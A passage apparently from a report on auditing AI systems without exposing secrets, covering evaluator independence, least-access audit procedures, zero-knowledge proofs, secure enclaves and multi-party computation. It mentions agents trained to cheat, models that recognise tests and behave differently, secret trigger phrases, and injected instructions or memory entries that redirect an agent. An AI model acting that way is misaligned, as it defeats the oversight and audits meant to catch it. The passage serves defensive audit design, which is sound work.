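Customers, investors and the public see only what an evaluator publishes. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". A Reuters story in The Indian Express then reported that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

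Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until those evaluators had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports and only redacted confidential information.

The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a company's method of rewarding its agents may have made them better than a rival's but also taught them to cheat. If the company removes the method from the report, readers have to take the evaluator's word that the method is dangerous.

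Anthropic's agreement with METR limits this problem by defining the redaction categories in advance. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Apollo's terms let OpenAI redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

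Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block an inconvenient statement by refusing to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An evaluator can also tell readers whether redacted material matters without revealing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on those models' unedited reasoning. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions.

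Redacted documents can be enough to show that a safety argument is weak. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. To confirm a safety argument, a reviewer would also have to check that the documents were accurate and complete.

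### Evaluators with other interests

A company that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR and Redwood were unusually candid about this pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site, but the work grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing from the published report. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

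Commercial ties make this pressure stronger. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators must be economically and operationally independent of the company they assess. But Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to train on Claude. A damaging report from Faculty could therefore hurt its parent's business.

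Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and that independence and transparency are critical. A large firm can supply staff that a small non-profit doesn't have. In October, Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's results would be most credible on narrow technical tests that others can repeat, and least credible where they depend on its judgement of whether Anthropic is being careful enough.

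Goodfire's independence is also in question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work for OpenAI, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. The assessment could still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

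Evaluators can also leak one developer's secrets to another. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can pass on know-how unintentionally. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded evaluation teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The observers could intimidate the staff whom evaluators want to interview. Barring simultaneous work protects trade secrets and does little harm to the audit if the evaluation organisation has enough people.

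More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims, which would make it easier to determine how much access each task needs. A developer could still avoid making claims about its most doubtful practices, so someone else should be able to add claims to test.

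### When a regulator asked for trading code

US financial regulators had a similar argument about automated trading. A trading program has many adversaries, because a competitor who could read its source code could predict its orders and trade ahead of them. A regulator might want the same code to find out why a market crashed.

In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The rule would have required certain firms to keep their trading source code in a repository and let the Commission and the Department of Justice inspect it under the rules for ordinary business records. Neither agency would have needed a subpoena, which a firm can contest in court.

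Trading firms objected that source code is different from ordinary records. A record of past trades lets an inspector check what a program did, while the code can help predict what it will do next. The firms also feared that hackers or departing officials would take the code from the government.

The Commission revised the proposal in November 2016. Firms would still have had to preserve their code, but officials would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners themselves to see it. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo dissented, arguing that the subpoena process gives property owners due process before the government takes what they own, and that the special call would let the Commission avoid that process.

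The Commission withdrew both versions in June 2020 without adopting either. It instead proposed principles requiring exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. Under these principles, an exchange can monitor and restrict orders without reading the programs that produce them.

The 2016 version distinguished preserving evidence from seeing it, which is also useful for AI agents. A developer can keep a sealed copy of every version of an agent and open one only after an incident, when an investigator can explain why the logs are not enough. This rule does little to help an overseer find a fault before it causes harm.

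### What the law gives regulators in confidence

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models than the American proposal would have given its regulator over trading code. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient to assess whether the developer is complying or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

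Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models, and may remove sensitive material from any summary they publish. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels of access partly because the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

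SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, relies on reports from companies. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and must report serious safety incidents. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they have to publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. The state gets confidential information, but the summary reflects what the company chose to assess.

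Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety plan, but the plan itself may be inadequate.

These rules focus on the most powerful models and on very serious harm, so they might not cover a retailer's pricing agent even if it cheated thousands of shoppers. The EU act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once the high-risk rules take effect, a national authority will be able to demand such a system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that tests, data and documents are not enough.

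### Choosing the least access that answers the question

An auditor can turn that condition into a procedure for any audit. Suppose the auditor has to check that a purchasing agent never offers more than its principal's price limit.

1. State the question and the acceptable error. "Is the agent safe?" has no natural stopping point. "Does the agent exceed its limit in fewer than one conversation in 1,000?" does.
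2. List the evidence that could answer it. The auditor could read past offers, send test messages, inspect the program that submits the offers, or analyse the language model's weights.
3. Work out what an adversary could do with each item. The real limit would help every seller, while the code that blocks excessive offers would help very few.
4. Remove what the question doesn't need. The auditor can give a test copy invented limits, such as $63 in one conversation and $118 in the next, and never see the real one.
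5. Start with the least harmful evidence that could settle the question. If the test copy stays within its limit in 3,000 independent conversations, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for conversations like those in the test.
6. Agree in advance on what would justify more access. An unexplained failure, or a sign that the agent can recognise a test, might entitle the auditor to inspect its internals. A regulator or an arbitrator should settle disputes, since the company under audit has an interest in refusing.
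7. Limit the access by person, purpose and time, and prevent copying where possible.
8. Publish the level of access along with the result, including anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.

An auditor can often verify a strict guarantee without examining the language model. Suppose a small separate program blocks every offer above the limit. The auditor can inspect that program and confirm that no offer can bypass it, which is more convincing than running millions of test conversations and reveals less about the agent.

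The table applies the same reasoning to other questions about the agent.

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within its limit last month? | Its offers and limits, compared by a program that returns only yes or no | A test copy shows nothing about past offers |
| Does it treat suppliers differently by nationality? | Paired queries that differ only in nationality | General accuracy figures could hide the difference |
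| Did training reward it for colluding? | The reward rules and a sample of training transcripts | Good behaviour in tests may not reflect what training rewarded |
| Will a secret phrase make it give in? | Gradients and other internals, without permission to copy the weights | Queries would probably miss the phrase |
| Do staff ignore its warnings? | Incident records and private interviews | The model contains no record of what staff did |

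Narrow answers can reveal more together than separately, as the two clues to the price cap did. The company should therefore record everything it has disclosed and repeat step 3 for the whole collection. It can also divide the questions among auditors who don't share their notes.

A company can look for faults that nobody has thought to ask about by giving a small team broad access with a few exclusions, as Anthropic did with METR, and letting the team decide where to look. If the team finds something suspicious, it can write a narrow question for a second auditor, who needs much less access to check the finding.

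## Proving a property without handing over the model

A company that gives an auditor even very limited access has to trust the auditor to keep what it sees secret. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that trust, because it proves that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The company runs the check on its own computers and sends the auditor a file, which the auditor can use to confirm that the result is right without seeing the agent.

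*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed overseeing automated decisions this way. Legal scholars had been asking for more transparency, which many took to mean publishing source code. But a tax agency that published its rule for choosing whom to audit would show tax cheats how to avoid an audit. Publication might not reassure honest taxpayers either, because someone picked for an audit could still wonder whether the agency had followed its rule or an official had singled them out.

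Under the proposal, the agency makes separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, a person's data and the decision. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. Because the agency commits to the rule before it sees the cases, it can't invent a rule afterwards to justify a decision. Using the same commitment for everyone shows that it applied the same rule to them all. If a court later orders the agency to disclose the rule, the court can check it against the commitment.

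Kroll and colleagues point out that an agency can also prove facts about the rule itself, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A developer could prove properties of an AI agent in the same way. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposed a similar scheme for checking secret records against secret rules.

### The guard proves its coverage

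Suppose an insurer will cover site A only if the guard is there with probability at least 0.6 each night. The operator doesn't want to reveal the exact probability. In the two-site game, the best probability of guarding site A is the damage an attack could do there divided by the total for both sites, so anyone who learns that this probability is 2/3 also learns that A is worth twice as much as B.

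The guard's policy is a cut-off *c*, a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each night, the guard uses its secret key to compute a number in that range and covers A if the number is below *c*. The operator has chosen 683, so the probability of covering A is 683/1,024, or about 66.7%. The insurer's condition requires *c* to be at least 615.

1. Commit to the policy. Publishing a hash of the cut-off wouldn't hide it, because an outsider could hash all 1,024 possible values and look for a match. The operator therefore adds a large random number *r* and publishes *C* = *g*<sup>*c*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *g* and *h* are public and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The random number hides *c*, and the operator can't later claim a different cut-off without solving a problem for which nobody knows a practical method. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the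 two hidden numbers.
2. Restate the claim. The operator subtracts 615 from 683 to get 68 and writes it as nine binary digits, 001000100. If the cut-off were below 615, the difference would be negative, and no nine binary digits could represent it.
3. Prove the claim. The operator commits to each digit separately. It then proves that each one is 0 or 1, and that together they equal the cut-off minus 615.
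4. Link the policy to the guard's actions. The operator has also committed to the key. After each night, it proves that the committed cut-off and key put the guard at the site recorded in the log.

The second half of step 3 shows how a proof can convince the insurer without revealing the cut-off. The insurer computes a number *D* from the published commitments. If the claim is true, *D* is a commitment to zero, so *D* = *h*<sup>*s*</sup> for some secret *s* that the operator knows. The operator picks a random number *t* and sends *T* = *h*<sup>*t*</sup>. The insurer replies with a random number *e*, and the operator answers with *z* = *t* + *es*. The insurer then checks that *h*<sup>*z*</sup> = *T* × *D*<sup>*e*</sup>.

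An operator making a false claim could prepare a correct answer for at most one value of *e*, and has no realistic chance of guessing which value the insurer will send. The answer doesn't reveal *s*, because the insurer never sees the random *t* that masks it. A similar exchange proves that each digit is 0 or 1.

In step 4, the insurer never gets the key, so it can't narrow down the cut-off as it could if the operator revealed the key after the season. It can still estimate the probability from the log.

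### From one number to a neural network

The same kind of proof works for a neural network, but it must cover far more arithmetic. The developer converts the weights to whole numbers, commits to them, and writes the model's calculation as simple conditions. For example, to prove that *y* is the larger of *a* and *b*, the developer shows that (*y* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) = 0 and that neither *y* − *a* nor *y* − *b* is negative. For harder functions, such as exponentials, the developer shows that each result appears in a public table.

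A large model produces billions of these conditions. The developer combines them into polynomials, which the auditor checks at random points. A false calculation leads to a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million of about 10<sup>76</sup> points. Checking a few points is therefore enough, so an auditor can take less than a second to verify a proof that took minutes to produce.

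*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into proofs about training, testing and inference (running a finished model). *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that covers all three. The developer first commits to its training data and model weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit function, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it ran the function on the same data and weights.

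Some of these audits were cheap. Estimating an item's rank in a small film recommender, which can show whether the system is suppressing that item, cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Checking a set of about 1,000 training images for a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which required training the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change, cost $8,456. The accuracy of the three image classifiers fell by less than one percentage point.

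Proofs of training are too slow for language models. ZKAudit needed up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on a single image. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took 882 seconds per step on a different image classifier. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes an earlier system, zkPoT, that proved the complete training of a logistic regression, a very simple model, on 4 GB of data. The overhead was about 4,000 times.

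Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this burden by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The score could measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or how differently it treats two groups.

The table compares these systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving a language model's outputs. The zkPoT and Kaizen figures come from Liang and colleagues, and the zkLLM figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proving times for zkPoT, Kaizen and zkLLMPoT leave out the initial commitment to the model or data, which took about an hour for zkPoT and two to four minutes for the other two.

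| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Complete training | About 1,000 | 600 s | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | 48–328 s | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| zkLLM | Language-model inference | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
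| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens of test text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s |

The zkLLMPoT times in the table are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so they haven't shown that a complete proof takes under a minute. By the same method, they estimate that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters would take 131 seconds.

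### How long a proof of a reply takes

Estimates of the time needed to prove a language model's replies differ widely. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, calculated by multiplying zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds by 2,000. But those 803 seconds already cover a sequence of 2,048 tokens, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). One pass over a finished reply produces the model's scores for every token in it, so a single proof taking about 13 minutes could cover most of what has to be proved.

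Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. That is roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, or about 20 seconds for a 1,000-token reply. Some of the improvement comes from a better chip. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. FlashProve does hide the weights, and according to *Sable* it takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token.

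Proving is still far slower than generating text. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, a prover for the small model GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens took less than a tenth of a second, while proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) independently tested another prover on a model with 270 million parameters and measured 57.1 tokens a minute, 89% of the speed the prover's developers had reported.

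Some shortcuts give up part of the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, so a provider could tamper with a single layer outside the sample without being detected. The paper reports one completed run on a 70-billion-parameter model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* produces a proof in milliseconds, but the proof contains some of the model's weights. That may be fine for a customer checking an open model, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose policy must stay secret.

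*Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. Sable and FlashProve weaken the claim that these proofs take too much computation for large models, but both are research systems, not commercial services. For now, the proofs suit simple policies, small pricing models and occasional decisions important enough to wait for. A company that needs a check on every reply could use sealed hardware that attests which code it ran. This takes less computation but requires trusting the chip.

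### When the property misses the point

A guard that stands at site A every night satisfies the insurer's condition but leaves site B unguarded. Site B's insurer would also want an upper limit, so the condition might require a probability between 0.6 and 0.75. If the policy can depend on the day of the week, the guard could cover A from Monday to Friday and B at weekends. It would be at A on 71% of nights, which is within the limits, but a thief could predict its location every night. The operator would have to prove that the probability stays within the limits each night, whatever happened before.

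Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful or wise. Kim (2017) goes further in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. For example, a lender could prove that its model never uses ethnicity even though the model relies on postcodes that reveal it. An auditor could ask for a proof that approval rates are similar across groups, but someone would still have to decide which differences are unfair.

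A model can also earn a valid certificate on an auditor's test data and then behave very differently on new data of the same kind, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. ZKAudit's proof of training doesn't help if the developer has manipulated the training data, since it shows only that the developer trained on the committed data.

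Their remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, and then to prove the model's result on those cases. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. With 10,000 cases and a pass mark of 7%, a model that meets the target will fail less than one time in 1,000, and a model whose true error rate is above 9% will pass less than one time in 1,000. With 40,000 cases, the pass mark can fall to 6%, and a model whose true error rate is above 7% will pass less than one time in 1,000. The next audit needs new cases because the developer has now seen these.

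Testing a bargaining agent on fresh random cases would probably still miss a secret phrase that makes the agent accept any price. But if a separate program blocks offers above the price limit, the developer can prove that the program does so for every possible input.

### Whether the certified model is the one at work

A provider could earn a certificate with a cautious model and then deploy a reckless one. To prevent this, Policharla proposes that the provider also prove that it answered every client's query with the certified model. The proof ties each output to the provider's commitment to the model's weights, and a counterpart's software could reject any reply without a valid proof. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the verifier first checks that this commitment matches the model the provider announced.

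If proving every reply takes too much computation, the overseer can check a random sample. The provider must commit to all its replies before it learns which ones it has to prove. If it uses the wrong model for 50 of 1,000 replies, an overseer who demands proofs for 60 replies chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. But if the provider substitutes only one reply, the overseer has a 94% chance of missing it, so a reply that closes a large deal should always come with a proof.

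Even a proof for every reply may certify only the model, while the agent also relies on instructions, memory and tools. If a certified model reads the instruction "accept any offer", it will do so, and the provider can still prove that the certified model produced the acceptance. Similarly, a seller might send a message that the agent saves to its memory as "the limit is now $150".

One of the three commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed covers the input, which suggests a partial answer. The provider could commit to the approved instructions and prove that each hidden input begins with them. It could also prove that each new memory follows from the previous one by an approved rule, which would show that nobody altered the memory between conversations. The seller's message could still get into the memory if the rule allowed it. A search engine or price database could sign its results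 so that the provider can't change them, but the signed results could still be false.

The proof also stops at the computer's output, so the insurer still needs an accurate log of where the guard actually went.

### Ten questions that find the cut-off

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but a series of answers can reveal the secret. Suppose the insurer can pick any number and ask whether the guard's cut-off is at least that number, and the operator must prove each answer. The insurer can then narrow down the cut-off by starting in the middle of the range and halving what remains with each question.

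| Question | Answer | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 512? | Yes | 512–1,023 |
| At least 768? | No | 512–767 |
| At least 640? | Yes | 640–767 |
| At least 704? | No | 640–703 |
| At least 672? | Yes | 672–703 |
| At least 688? | No | 672–687 |
| At least 680? | Yes | 680–687 |
| At least 684? | No | 680–683 |
| At least 682? | Yes | 682–683 |
| At least 683? | Yes | 683 |

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities, so the insurer always finds the exact cut-off, even though every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. The ten questions could come from ten different people who later share the answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) masks the weights with fresh randomness in every proof so that publishing many proofs doesn't gradually expose them, but neither masking nor better cryptography can hide what the answers imply.

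Answering the original question, whether the cut-off is at least 615, reveals less, but a "yes" still rules out 615 of the 1,024 values and leaves 409. Publishing an exact score would usually reveal more than proving that the score falls within an acceptable range.

Some audit functions are more intrusive than a threshold check. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could measure how well a model predicts a particular passage, because an unusually good prediction is a sign that the model memorised it in training. An auditor who could test any number of passages could find out which private documents a company had trained on.

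An operator can limit these leaks by limiting the questions it answers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer may decline an audit function that would just reveal its training data. But a refusal can also leak information. If the operator proves every "yes" and declines whenever the answer is "no", each refusal reveals a "no", and the insurer can keep halving the range as before. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions before the operator commits to a policy, and the operator should have to answer all of them.

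They can also combine several conditions into one question, such as whether the cut-off is between 615 and 768 and has stayed the same all season. A "yes" then covers everything the insurer needs, although a "no" doesn't reveal which condition failed. Whichever three questions the insurer chooses, the answers will leave at least 128 of the 1,024 cut-offs possible in some cases. A limit on the number of questions has to apply to all overseers together and carry over from one season to the next, unless the operator picks a new cut-off unrelated to the old one.

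## Auditing inside sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the auditor, but the developer still sees the auditor's test, because it has to run it, and could train its next model to pass. A secure enclave can keep both the model and the test secret. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that runs code its operator can't read, and it can attest which code ran.

### How a secret model meets a secret test

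Suppose an auditor has written 3,000 messages that try to trick a purchasing agent into exceeding its price limit. The auditor won't show them to the developer, and the developer won't hand over the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave lets them run the test anyway:

1. Agree on a program. It loads the model and the messages, runs the test, releases the failure rate and shuts down. Both sides approve the code.
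2. Start the enclave. The machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. Attest. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and a random number that the person checking has just sent, which shows that the report is fresh.
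4. Check the report. Each side uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed it, and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
5. Upload the secrets. Each side encrypts its own so that only this enclave can read them.
6. Run the test and release only the agreed result.

The public key has to be in the signed report. Otherwise the company running the machine could forward a genuine report alongside its own key and read whatever the two sides sent.

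A hash is also of little use unless people know which software produces it. Trask and colleagues (2026) therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file. Even one person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

Sometimes the code is secret too. A developer can hide parts of it if software in the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that could send data out.

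The UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tried an early version of this kind of audit in 2024, using GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which outside evaluators tested one of its models while both sides kept their data private (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't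 see the prompts or the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not the computation.

### Linking the audit to the model in use

A good test result doesn't help a customer who can't tell which model is answering. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step protocol that connects the test result to the model the customer is using.

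1. Prepare. This step is optional. The provider loads its model into an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing the weights less precisely. The enclave signs hashes of both versions, so that others can confirm that one came from the other.
2. Audit. The provider loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which the code can't interfere with anything else. It then publishes a single overall score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to the exact model and test.
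3. Use. The enclave that serves customers fetches these statements from the log and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. With each reply, it signs a record linking the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

After a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could use this kind of record to prove in court that the audited model was driving.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. They tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table gives speed, cost and two of the benchmark scores.

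| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to the scores and slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the run without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the run with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and some newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, including the one used in the Gemini trial.

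The signed hashes prove that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike, and the compressed model's lower accuracy shows that they sometimes differ. A rare failure might occur in only one of them, so a provider that serves the full model should have that model audited if the hardware allows it.

### Looking inside without taking the weights

A single score won't explain why an agent failed, or reveal that it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Models increasingly do recognise tests, which is why evaluators such as Apollo Research want access to internals. The 2026 proposal *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* would give it to them through three components:

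- an enclave that holds the model
- a standard interface that shows the auditor signals from inside the model without revealing the weights themselves
- a governed exit that limits what leaves the enclave

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has described an architecture of this kind and tested parts of it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the signals the architecture offers. The right-hand column of the table suggests how an auditor of a bargaining agent might use each one.

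| Signal | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next | Train a small classifier to detect when the agent recognises a test |
| Steering, which changes those numbers while the model runs | Suppress that recognition and see whether the agent still obeys its price limit |
| Expert routing, which shows which of the model's specialised parts handle a token | Find a phrase that activates a part the agent otherwise hardly uses |
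| Input gradients | Search for a secret phrase that makes the agent give in |

The interface matters because attestation verifies only the program that the enclave started with. *INTCC* (2026) points out that this doesn't cover what a user asks later. An auditor looking for unknown problems will think of new questions after seeing the first answers. If the developer has to approve each new program, as in the Gemini trial, the audit is slow and the developer learns what the auditor suspects. The two sides could instead approve a fixed menu of measurements once and let the auditor choose from it freely.

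The exit then has to prevent the auditor from copying the model out piece by piece. Leaking all the weights of a model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 2,000 years through an exit that released one megabyte a day.

Raw activations are the riskiest thing to release. If a layer multiplies lists of 6,000 numbers by a fixed table of weights, an auditor with 6,000 suitable pairs of input and output lists could solve for the whole table. The auditor's program should therefore analyse the activations inside the enclave and send out only a summary, such as the share of conversations in which the agent recognised that it was being tested.

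A dishonest auditor could smuggle out weights even in a summary, by encoding them in the last digits of a score. A score with 15 decimal places can carry about 50 bits of information. Rounding it to a whole percentage reduces that to fewer than seven.

These limits protect large secrets much better than small ones. Ten bits won't reveal anything useful about 744 billion weights, but they were enough to find the guard's exact cut-off.

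*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is a design that has yet to be built and tested.

### The cost of reading internals

Pour Demain's tests ran on a platform made by Tinfoil, which also published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account of the tests. They used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in normal operation and by 33% when the auditor's software was reading activations.

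The difference comes from the link between the main processor and the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. Normally, the processor records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The software that copies out activations can't run during a replay, so when it is in use the processor has to send each operation separately. In an enclave, this traffic crosses an encrypted link.

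The 33% figure compares the slow method inside an enclave with the same method outside one. In a more detailed breakdown, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with activations read, and 2.168 seconds with activations read inside an enclave. The audit therefore runs at about a fifth of normal speed, though most of the slowdown would occur without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow method only for the layers under inspection.

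Enclaves may slow faster chips by a larger percentage. Tinfoil (2026) notes that Nvidia claims "nearly identical throughput" for enclaves on its newer Blackwell chips. But Phala, another company that sells enclave services, measured throughput losses of 13–22% on one Blackwell chip, the B300, and up to 25% for models that route tokens to specialised parts. A slower chip running the same software lost only about 10%. The faster chip finishes its calculations sooner, but the encrypted link doesn't speed up to match.

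### Computing on shared secrets

Secure multi-party computation protects both secrets without special hardware. It lets people calculate a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing how much they own.

A single multiplication shows how it can work. Suppose the developer's secret weight is 7 and the auditor's secret input is 5, and they keep only the last two digits of every result. A helper who knows neither secret gives the developer the numbers 20 and 64, and gives the auditor 31 and 56. All four look random, but the helper chose them so that 64 + 56 ends in the same two digits as 20 × 31.

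1. The developer adds 20 to its weight and sends the auditor 27. The auditor adds 31 to its input and sends the developer 36. The added numbers hide the secrets.
2. The developer calculates 7 × 36 + 64 = 316 and keeps 16.
3. The auditor calculates 56 − 27 × 31 = −781, adds 800 and keeps 19.

The two shares add up to 35, which is 7 × 5, but neither reveals anything alone. The two sides shouldn't combine them yet, because an auditor who learned that the product was 35 could divide by 5 to get 7. They keep calculating with shares and combine only the shares of the final result.

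A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and simple steps such as picking the larger of two numbers require further messages. The table compares this method with the other two.

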